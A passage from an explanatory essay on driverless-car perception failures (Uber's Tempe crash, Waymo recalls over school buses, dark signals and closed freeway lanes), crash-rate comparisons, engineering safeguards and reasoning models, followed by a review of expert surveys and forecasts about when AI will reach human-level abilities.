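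The software never labelled the woman a pedestrian, which was a perception error. But it had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and an object's motion can be expected to continue even if the object hasn't been identified. Psychologists test babies for this expectation of continuity. Even the right label would have helped only if it had lasted, because the software didn't assign a goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk either, and had to rely on their movements to predict that they would cross.

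The planning software then made things worse. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would cause violent braking, so in an emergency the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. It did not warn the operator when the delay began. If the car could no longer avoid a collision after that second, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact.

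An earlier correct prediction would have allowed the car to stop in time. The car was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact, travelling at 20 metres a second. Uber limited braking to 7 m/s² and allowed it to increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits the car needed about 42 metres to stop, or 62 with the one-second delay. Only about 22 metres were left when the software detected the emergency.

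The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it criticized Uber's safety culture. It also reported a simulation by Volvo, the car's maker, of the car's ordinary emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. In the simulation, which assumed perfect sensors, the braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of Herzberg's walk and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. This braking was a standard feature of a 2017 family car and did not rely on common sense.

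Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to brake as hard as the software's limits allowed even if a collision was unavoidable. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before impact.

### Stopping for a school bus and then driving on

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, and wait. In autumn 2025, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, were stopping and then setting off again too early. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of car safety, attributes this to software features that keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In some cases, the software determined that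 the car might be in the school bus's way and should move on.

The car had detected the bus and responded to it, so its mistake was a wrong inference about what the bus was waiting for. Anyone who knows why school buses stop would not have made it. But the features had existed for some time without causing this behaviour, which began with a software release in August 2025 that changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. Cars running the earlier software had therefore avoided the mistake without having any more common sense. Waymo's fix made the cars prioritise staying stopped for the bus over getting out of its way, and by 17 November the company had installed it on all 3,067 cars.

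Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after the fix, and that NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix had been adequate. Austin's school district alone had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car drove on while a pupil was crossing.

At least one later violation had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent the company's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past with the bus's stop arms still out. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. The employee and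 the other drivers presumably had common sense, so common sense does not always prevent such violations.

### Thousands of dark traffic lights

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) estimates that a power cut on 20 December 2025 hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars stopped in the road and blocked traffic.

The cars' software was designed to treat a junction with a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo, quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes a car requests confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go. This works when one light is broken, but during the power cut so many cars sent requests at once that the staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the jams. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports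 that mobile networks also failed, which is a serious risk for a fleet that depends on remote help.

So the failure was mostly a lack of capacity. The cars also failed to make an inference that people make. A person who passes a third dark light in a row realizes that the power is out and stops wondering about each one. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo chose to supply this knowledge from outside, with an update that gives the cars information about regional power cuts. The update may not solve another problem, raised in the Stanford commentary. Some of the cars were blocking each other, and a system that treats each car separately may struggle to work out which one has to move first.

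### Closed freeway lanes

The most serious case of 2026 included perception errors. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April in which Waymo cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a lane. Waymo said the software had failed to recognize the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. In June the company updated 3,871 cars to recognize construction zones better, give them more priority and slow down when they might be in one.

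Closed-lane incidents were happening again by the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, notes that Waymo released another update on 6 November to reduce the risk. The three later incidents suggest that it didn't work. The dates are slightly uncertain, since Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates an entry by three cars to 5 November.

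California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways from 11 November. The state also cited an incident in which a Waymo car tried to pass police officers holding back traffic (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then paused freeway driving everywhere, which affected five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It recalled all 4,488 cars. Nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents. At the end of November, the company still had no permanent remedy.

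A cone is easy to detect, but a driverless car must also recognize that a row of cones closes the whole lane, including gaps wide enough to drive through. Similarly, a patrol car holding back all the traffic on a freeway looks much like any slow vehicle unless the viewer understands what the officer is trying to do. It is unclear from the recall reports how much of this the networks had inferred, but the first remedy had to improve both recognition and priorities.

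Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, after a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car followed the officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer, and Rivers describes the problem as a failure to *stay* stopped. If the car moved off because it could no longer detect the officer, it treated a hidden person as gone, which is the mistake psychologists test for when they roll a ball behind a screen. Hogan notes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the recall needed only a software update, so the cars could stay in service.

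NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an earlier recall of cars whose perception had worked. They detected a flooded lane on a fast road and slowed down but did not stop. According to NHTSA, Waymo updated its maps and tightened the weather limits on where the cars could drive as a stopgap.

An attentive driver with common sense would probably have avoided nearly all of these failures, but other remedies may also work, and sooner. Keeping an object's history would have helped in Tempe, and more remote staff would have helped in San Francisco. The closed lanes are the best argument that cars need more than such fixes, because Waymo's cars still drove into them after at least two updates.

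### A child behind a parked car

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA opened an investigation and recorded one injury. Waymo said that the child ran out from behind a tall parked SUV, and that the car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The company estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

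If that account is right, there was no perception error. The question is whether the car should already have been going more slowly, as a driver would after seeing a ball roll into the road. Braking at a constant rate *a* over a distance *d* reduces the speed according to

$$v_{\text{impact}}^2 = v_{\text{start}}^2 - 2ad$$

With speeds in miles per hour, Waymo's figures make the last term about 17² − 6² = 253. A car that started braking at the same place at less than √253, or about 15.9 mph, would have stopped before reaching the child. This calculation is rough, and slowing down would also have changed the timing, but a driver who expected children near a school at drop-off time and slowed by 2 mph might have avoided the collision. A better detector could not have done this, because there was nothing to detect until the child appeared.

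### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Individual cases can't show whether a system is safer than people. Waymo claims that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure that Rivers repeats. A percentage like this can rest on very few crashes. In 2025 Kusano and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with a human benchmark and found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 99%. The interval is wide because the cars had only about two such crashes, compared with about 13 expected at the human rate.

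The researchers counted every crash regardless of fault. They compared the cars with human drivers in the same cities and adjusted for Waymo driving more in some districts than in others. The comparison for minor injuries is less certain because they had to estimate how many of those crashes people never report. Insurance claims avoid some of these problems. A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million miles and found two injury claims, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers.

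Waymo's staff took part in both studies, so a study by an outside team using its own benchmark would be more convincing. The human averages include drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety equipment, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. The 2025 comparison also left out freeways, where Waymo later had its worst trouble. Even so, the choice of benchmark alone is unlikely to explain a fall of this size.

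Deaths can't yet be compared precisely. US drivers kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was lower. NHTSA noted in 2025 that Waymo had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million a week. Even without fleet growth, Waymo's total would reach about 240 million miles by the end of November 2026.

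Crash rates also miss much of the behaviour that matters here. None of the 11 closed-lane incidents caused a collision, so they would not appear in these statistics. A fleet can do things no sensible driver would and still have an excellent crash record, partly because it brakes quickly, never gets tired and has sensors facing in every direction.

### Relying on cameras

Tesla's driver-assistance system relies on cameras and does not use lidar. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one that killed a pedestrian. The agency was investigating whether the system could detect that its cameras had lost visibility and respond properly. A year later it opened another investigation, into cars that ran red lights or drove into the wrong lane. Poor visibility does not obviously explain that behaviour,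 so extra sensors might not prevent it.

Opening an investigation does not establish that there is a defect. These cars also had a driver who was supposed to supervise, so their record can't be compared directly with Waymo's. The Tempe crash gives some idea of what other sensors can add to cameras. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, while she became visible in the camera recordings only about two seconds before. The NTSB cautioned that a person could have seen considerably more that night than the fleet-monitoring camera's video showed.

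### Safeguards and standards

In 2020, Sämann and colleagues recommended several ordinary safeguards, including the use of more than one kind of sensor. Another is an ensemble, a group of networks with different designs or training data that do the same job. If the networks disagree, something may be wrong. The engineers also suggested using a slow but reliable network to check a faster one, and changing the training error so that missing a pedestrian in the car's path counts more than missing one elsewhere.

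A car also needs a realistic estimate of how likely its network is to be wrong. Networks tend to be overconfident, and a simple correction called temperature scaling reduces this. The network gives each label *i* a score *z*, and the probability becomes

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the scores are 2 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "poster". With *T* = 1, the network is 88% confident that it has found a pedestrian. If tests show that it is right only 73% of the time in such cases, engineers can set *T* to 2, which lowers the confidence to 73%. Adjusting *T* never changes which label scores highest, so it can't fix a wrong answer, but it lets the planning software slow the car when the answer is doubtful.

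This estimate is least reliable for things unlike the training data, so engineers add separate detectors for unfamiliar input. One method stores the network's internal values for the training images and raises an alarm when a new image's values are far from all the stored ones. A child in a dinosaur suit might trigger the alarm. The car could then keep its distance, even though the alarm doesn't identify the child.

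Such safeguards work only if the rest of the system responds well. Uber's software could label objects as unknown, but it then treated them as stationary. Waymo's cars sent staff more requests for confirmation than they could handle. A cruder safeguard is to limit where and when the car drives, which Waymo did for both floods and freeways when it had no complete fix.

The draft standard that Sämann and colleagues found unhelpful became ISO 21448 in 2022 and now covers all levels of automation. It deals with systems that are unsafe even when no part has broken. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles, including the choice of training data. UL 4600 requires what the engineers wanted, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. These documents mainly prescribe a process, and developers set many of the targets themselves.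 They are voluntary in the United States, where carmakers can put driving software on the road without federal approval. As the Waymo cases show, the regulator often acts after something has gone wrong.

### Adding a model that reasons

Developers have begun to add multimodal models to driving systems, hoping that general knowledge will help with rare situations. In 2024, researchers at Waymo described EMMA, an experimental system based on Google's Gemini that takes camera images and writes the car's future path as text. In tests on recorded drives, its planning improved by 6.7% when it first wrote out its reasoning about the scene. EMMA could process only a few frames at a time and could not use lidar or radar.

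The design that Waymo described in December 2025 keeps those sensors. A fast network combines data from cameras, lidar and radar. A slower multimodal model, trained with Gemini, interprets unusual scenes from the camera images. Another network uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and propose a path, which a separate layer checks. In Waymo's example of a burning vehicle ahead, the fast network may find a clear lane beside it, while the slower model can signal that the car should go another way.

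This is the sort of knowledge that the engineers of 2020 thought was missing. But Waymo's description gives no figure for how many failures the slower model prevents, and the closed-lane incidents of 2026 came later. If the cars were using the system as described, it was not enough to prevent those incidents.

Nvidia has published more measurements for Alpamayo-R1, a model it described in 2025. Its training examples link each driving decision to a cause in the scene, such as slowing down because a pedestrian is about to cross. The model writes a short explanation of this kind, and a path generator uses it, along with the model's other information about the scene, to produce the route. The path generator could in principle ignore the explanation, so Nvidia also used reinforcement learning to reward the model when its explanation matched its actions.

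Alpamayo-R1 planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that only predicted paths. In simulation, it had at least a quarter fewer close encounters with other road users. Nvidia also ran it in a real car, where each decision took 99 milliseconds. A car at the speed of the one in Tempe travels about 2 metres in that time. The road test shows that a reasoning model can be fast enough to drive, but the evidence that it drives more safely comes from recordings and simulation.

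Serious crashes are too rare to provide that evidence easily. Showing that a new version has a quarter fewer would require around 220 serious crashes with the old version for comparison. At the rate in Waymo's 2025 study, that would take about six billion miles of driving, or 60 years at two million miles a week. Less serious mistakes are more frequent and therefore easier to count. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times in 40 days, so a few months of driving could be enough to show whether a model that interpreted traffic cones correctly reduced these errors.

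## Expert surveys and forecasts

Sämann and colleagues based their low short-term expectations on the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. Respondents forecast when machines could do every task or every job, and when AI would reach 32 narrower milestones. None of the questions was about common sense itself, brain-inspired methods or the mistakes of a car's neural network, so Sämann and colleagues' inference was indirect.

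### What researchers expected in 2016

Grace and colleagues invited 1,634 researchers, and 21% took part. The survey asked most of them when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some gave the years by which they thought the chance of this would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, while others estimated the chance that it would happen within 10, 25 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. On the averaged curve, the chance reached 10% after nine years and 50% after 45 years, in 2061.

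Such an average can hide a lot of disagreement. If one researcher is 90% sure that machines will reach that level by 2050 and another gives it a 10% chance, the average is 50%, although neither thinks the odds are even. In 2016, the average forecast reached 50% after 30 years among people who had been undergraduates in Asia, and after 74 years among those who had been undergraduates in North America.

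A smaller group was asked when machines could do every *occupation*, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. Their average forecast reached a 50% chance only after 122 years, 77 years later than the forecast for tasks. This gap is odd because jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

Nobody knows why the questions about tasks and jobs got different answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which covers two later surveys with the same gap, suggests some possible reasons. Only the people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about jobs first had to consider particular occupations, such as surgeon, which may have made full automation seem harder.

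With either wording, the survey the engineers cited supported low expectations of human-level AI in the short term. But the respondents also expected AI to reach 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years. One was recognizing a new kind of object after seeing a single labelled picture, which is much closer to what the engineers wanted than a machine that can do everything.

### How the task forecasts turned out

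The table lists five milestones and one job from the 2016 survey, mostly those closest to perception and everyday knowledge. The theorems are there for contrast. Each date is when respondents, on average, thought there would be a 50% chance that AI could do the task.

| Task | Even odds by | Forecast as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | Start of 2022 | Too early |
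| Recognize a new kind of object from one labelled picture as well as a person does | Late 2025 | Probably too early |
| Answer open-ended factual questions, using the internet, better than an expert | Spring 2026 | Hard to score |
| Drive a truck better and more cheaply than a person | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Play an unfamiliar computer game like a human beginner within ten minutes | Autumn 2028 | Arguably too late |
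| Routinely prove publishable theorems without help | About 2060 | Decades too late |

Respondents to the 2023 survey still listed laundry among the tasks that would probably become feasible in the next ten years, so the forecast of 2022 was too early. The forecast for recognizing objects was probably too early as well. In Rasheed and colleagues' autumn 2026 comparison, GPT-6 Astra was still well behind people at recognizing what is in an image. Those tests did not measure learning from one picture, but a model that far behind people at recognition in general is unlikely to match them after a single example.

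One sample question for the internet task was what it means if your lights dim when you turn on the microwave. A chatbot can explain this easily, but the milestone requires it to do better than an electrician. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, about two years before the forecast date for the games milestone. But ARC-AGI-3's games are simple, and the milestone covers randomly chosen games, including difficult ones.

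The largest error was in mathematics. By 2023 researchers had already brought their forecast for publishable theorems forward to about 2045 (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, preprint). They gave even odds that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by about 2050. In September 2026, 25 Fields medallists accepted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that AI could now solve major problems. That November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium problems, 24 years ahead of the forecast.

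The experts were too optimistic about when AI would fold laundry and far too pessimistic about when it would do advanced mathematics. This fits the finding by Rasheed and colleagues that models tend to be better at what people study than at what people pick up as toddlers. People learn much of common sense as toddlers, so rapid progress in mathematics is only weak evidence that common sense will arrive equally early.

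Before 2026 the task forecasts had looked quite good. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, gave them a Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Here *N* is the number of milestones, and *p* is the probability the experts gave that AI would reach a milestone by March 2023. The outcome *o* is 1 if AI had reached it by then and 0 if not. A milestone the experts gave 70% adds 0.09 to the sum if AI reached it and 0.49 if not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

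The experts scored 0.21 (lower is better), slightly better than always answering 50%. By Levermore's count, they had expected AI to reach nine milestones by then, and it had reached ten. Their score would have been worse if they had expected everything 1.5 times later (0.26) or 1.5 times sooner (0.29), so there was no sign of a general bias towards early or late dates. These figures depend on Levermore's judgement of whether AI had reached each milestone, which wasn't always obvious.

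Some individual forecasts were still too late and others too early. *Atari early*, a blog post about the same survey, notes that AI mastered a set of Atari games ahead of schedule, while human-level play at Angry Birds was overdue. Averaging over 32 tasks cancels out such errors, but that doesn't help someone who needs to know about one ability, as the engineers did.

### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

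Grace and colleagues repeated their survey twice, with nearly the same questions. The dates below are for even odds.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Every task | Every job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

(The later paper gives 2136 for jobs in 2016, two years earlier than 122 years would imply.)

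The forecast date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 13 years earlier in the 14 months before the 2023 survey. ChatGPT's release during those months may have changed many researchers' minds. The 2023 survey added researchers from four more publication venues, but those from the original two conferences gave very similar answers to the full group, so the addition doesn't explain the shift.

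Forecasts for single tasks changed much less, moving one year earlier on average between 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues also compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016, and found that 15 had moved later and three had moved earlier. Researchers had therefore become more optimistic about machines that can do everything but more pessimistic about many of the steps along the way, and it is hard to see how both changes could be right.

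The format of the question affected forecasts more than the year of the survey did. In 2023, people who named a year for each probability gave even odds of AI being able to do every task within 17 years. For people who gave a probability for each year, the figure was 34 years. That 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift between surveys that made the 2023 survey famous. The two formats are logically equivalent, and nobody knows which gives more accurate forecasts, so Grace and colleagues combine them with equal weight.

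The researchers also asked people to name a job that would be among the last for machines to take over. The most common category in 2023 was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers. This looks like a poor guess after AI's results in mathematics in 2026.

Grace and colleagues see signs that their respondents are not accurate forecasters. Answers depend on how questions are worded and vary so widely that most must be far from the truth. Grace and colleagues still think AI researchers are among the people best placed to make an educated guess. Other methods also give widely differing dates. The mathematical models of AI progress listed in their paper have medians from 2052 to after the year 3000. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for general AI fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 by 2025.

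O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection to the 2023 survey in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. They argue that researchers have no special access to the future, so asking them for probabilities gives their guesses undeserved authority, and that the survey's format hides how uncertain and varied their views are. The second point is only partly fair, since Grace and colleagues published the spread of answers as well as the averages. But readers who quote only "2047" leave out that spread, and the engineers' phrase about low short-term success left out the spread of the 2016 results in much the same way.

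### Whether scaling up would be enough

A survey published in 2025 came closer to the engineers' doubt about principles. *Future of AI Research* (Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence [AAAI], 2025) combined essays by a panel of 24 experienced researchers with a survey of the AI community. Of the 475 respondents, about a fifth were students, two thirds gave a university as their main affiliation, and just over half were in North America.

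The best-known result is that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is weaker support for Sämann and colleagues than it appears, because the question was about scaling up, which usually means using more data, more computing power and bigger networks. A respondent could doubt that this will be enough but still disagree with Sämann and colleagues, expecting current learning principles to produce AGI with a new network layout or training objective.

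LeCun, who has hopes for video-prediction networks, is a good example. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, narrows the result in another way by mentioning only language models, although the question covered all current approaches.

The question about reasoning is more relevant, and 62% of those who answered it thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. Symbolic techniques work with explicit rules and symbols, as McCarthy's advice taker was meant to. This view is close to the hybrid of learning and conventional programming that Marcus proposed in 2020. The 62% also counts more directly against current learning principles than the 76%, although a network could learn something like symbols in training, as the experiments by Li and Webb suggest.

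It is unclear how many people these percentages represent, because respondents chose which of the 17 topics to answer questions on. About 55% (roughly 260 people) chose reasoning, and 31% (roughly 150) chose embodied AI, the study of robots and other systems that act in the physical world. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the 76% is based on far fewer than 475 people, probably those most interested in the subject.

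The essay on embodied AI is one of the few places in this literature where experts discuss common sense itself. It argues that text leaves out the everyday knowledge people take for granted, which a robot can get only by interacting with the world, not by passively watching video. But the essay also describes robots that learn by reward over very many trials, and finds "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to human-level performance. The panel's doubt was therefore about learning without acting, and current learning principles include learning by acting.

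AAAI conducted its study between summer 2024 and spring 2025. According to The Decoder, the researchers identified long-term planning, continual learning and a deeper understanding of physical reality as weaknesses of AI systems at the time. Planning has improved a great deal since then, at least in games like those of ARC-AGI-3, but continual learning has not improved in the same way, because a large model's weights still don't change while it plays.

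### A panel that answers every month

The surveys by Grace and colleagues were years apart and mostly reached different people each time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a project in which the Forecasting Research Institute asks the same panel new questions every month. The institute has recruited more than 300 experts, about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Superforecasters are people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting contests, and they may not know much about AI.

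In April and May 2026 the panel forecast AGI, as Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports. The definition was a commercial system that beats nine out of ten professionals at 90% or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also had to cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. (A footnote in the same article describes a stricter standard, top human performance.)

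The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

Anyone who quotes "2050" without the condition makes AGI sound closer than the experts thought. Multiplying the two medians gives a rough chance of

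$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$$

or 40%, that the panel will recognize AGI by 2050. Even odds would come some years later, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That is between 2050 and 2065.

The experts were also forecasting the panel's opinion, and such questions are easy to misread. Someone who expects 30% of a jury to vote "guilty" doesn't necessarily think there is a 30% chance that the defendant did it. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel's first results, found that the institute had made this type of error in reporting one answer. The institute corrected the announcement and the full report.

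Frequent surveys make it possible to check short-term forecasts quickly. The panel forecast the length of the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The evaluator METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by December. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model, which was most of the increase the median expert had expected by December.

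This suggests that the panel's longer forecasts for software may also be too cautious. It is less informative about 2050, because a forecast of AGI depends on every non-physical occupation, including those where AI progresses slowly.

### Individual forecasts

Company leaders have given some of the earliest dates. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted at Davos in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. Elon Musk had predicted in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single person by the end of 2025.

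Musk's date was too early by any standard that includes common sense. In early 2026 the best models still failed at the ARC-AGI-3 games and at simple questions like the one about the boat and the repair dock. Amodei's forecast runs to the end of 2027. It looks much more plausible for mathematics and programming than for counting objects in a picture, where models still trailed ordinary adults in autumn 2026. Both men run companies that benefit when investors expect rapid progress.

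People without a company to promote have given early dates too. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a forecasting exercise for 2025 in which the median participant expected AI to be better than people at every cognitive task by 2030. The group was about right on that year's benchmark scores, underestimated the growth in AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. However, the participants were volunteers, and people who expect AI to change everything soon are probably more likely to take part.

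In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was the speed of progress in mathematics.

The weak point of this argument is the step from mathematics to other fields. A computer can check a proof, so a model can practise on millions of problems and earn a reward for each correct answer. Much of AI research also has measurable results, which makes Patel's forecast for that field easier to accept. But the only way to check whether a person at the kerb is about to cross is to wait and see what they do.

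Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. He also put about a 20% chance on an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, producing systems better than any human expert before 2029. Full automation is a more demanding standard than matching experts because it includes physical work, so Patel and Erdil disagree less than the ten years between their dates suggest. They still disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is.

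Some critics, including LeCun, dispute how AGI will be reached and put less emphasis on when. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) argued that the industry had invested about half a trillion dollars in the idea that scaling alone would produce AGI, and that the idea had failed. The successes of 2026 don't settle whether he is right, because today's models also depend on reinforcement learning and on software that manages their memory. Supporters and critics of scaling can both cite those successes as evidence.

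None of these forecasts is specifically about common sense. Patel's is about experts, who are experts because they know things most people don't. AI could match the best specialist in every field by 2030 and still miss what a photograph implies, as GPT-6 Astra often did in the tests by Guo and colleagues.

### Who answers

Most researchers invited to take a survey don't reply, and they may differ from those who do. Grace and colleagues checked for differences in 2016 by collecting public information on 399 people who had not replied. The non-respondents had been in the field longer, 11.1 years on average compared with 8.6 for respondents, and had more citations. Neither seniority nor citations predicted a respondent's forecast, so these differences probably had little effect on the result.

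Interest in the subject could matter more, and it is harder to measure. Grace and colleagues left the topic out of their invitations and offered payment so that people without strong views would also take part. In 2023 only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people, so enthusiasts are unlikely to have dominated the survey. Most of the forecasts therefore came from people who had not thought much about the question.

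In an older survey by Müller and Bostrom, 72 of the 170 respondents had attended a conference on AGI and only 29 were among the most-cited researchers in AI, as Walsh points out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). The AGI group was also the most likely to complete the survey. People who choose to work on AGI presumably think it is achievable, so their answers are weak evidence of what the rest of the field believes.

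Even a large survey can have a low response rate. In 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people to take what they think is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. They analysed answers from 4,260 respondents, about 4% of those invited. The response rate they report is 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey.

### Forecasts about driving

Truck driving is the item in these surveys closest to the engineers' work. In 2016 researchers expected AI to be able to do this job better and more cheaply than people by 2027. Region made unusually little difference, with medians between 10 and 13 years for Asia, Europe and North America. In 2022 and 2023 researchers gave later dates for truck driving than in 2016, even though they expected AI to be able to do every task sooner than they had before, presumably because they had noticed how slowly driverless vehicles were spreading.

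The forecast of 2027 now looks too early as well. Long-distance trucks drive mostly on freeways, where Waymo's cars were still entering closed lanes in November 2026. A truck company might do better than Waymo, which carries passengers, but a truck that entered a closed lane would be more dangerous than a car.

Even a correct date for truck drivers would not show when perception failures will become rare, because driving a truck profitably also depends on planning, maintenance and cost. The monthly panel's forecast of AGI is even less useful because its definition leaves out physical occupations. By that definition, AGI could arrive before cars stop misreading traffic cones or decades afterward.

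None of these surveys isolates what AGI research might contribute to safer perception. Forecasters would need a narrower question, such as how many times driverless cars will enter closed lanes per million miles in 2028, with and without a model that reasons about the scene. A company could then check the forecasts by running both versions of its software on similar roads.
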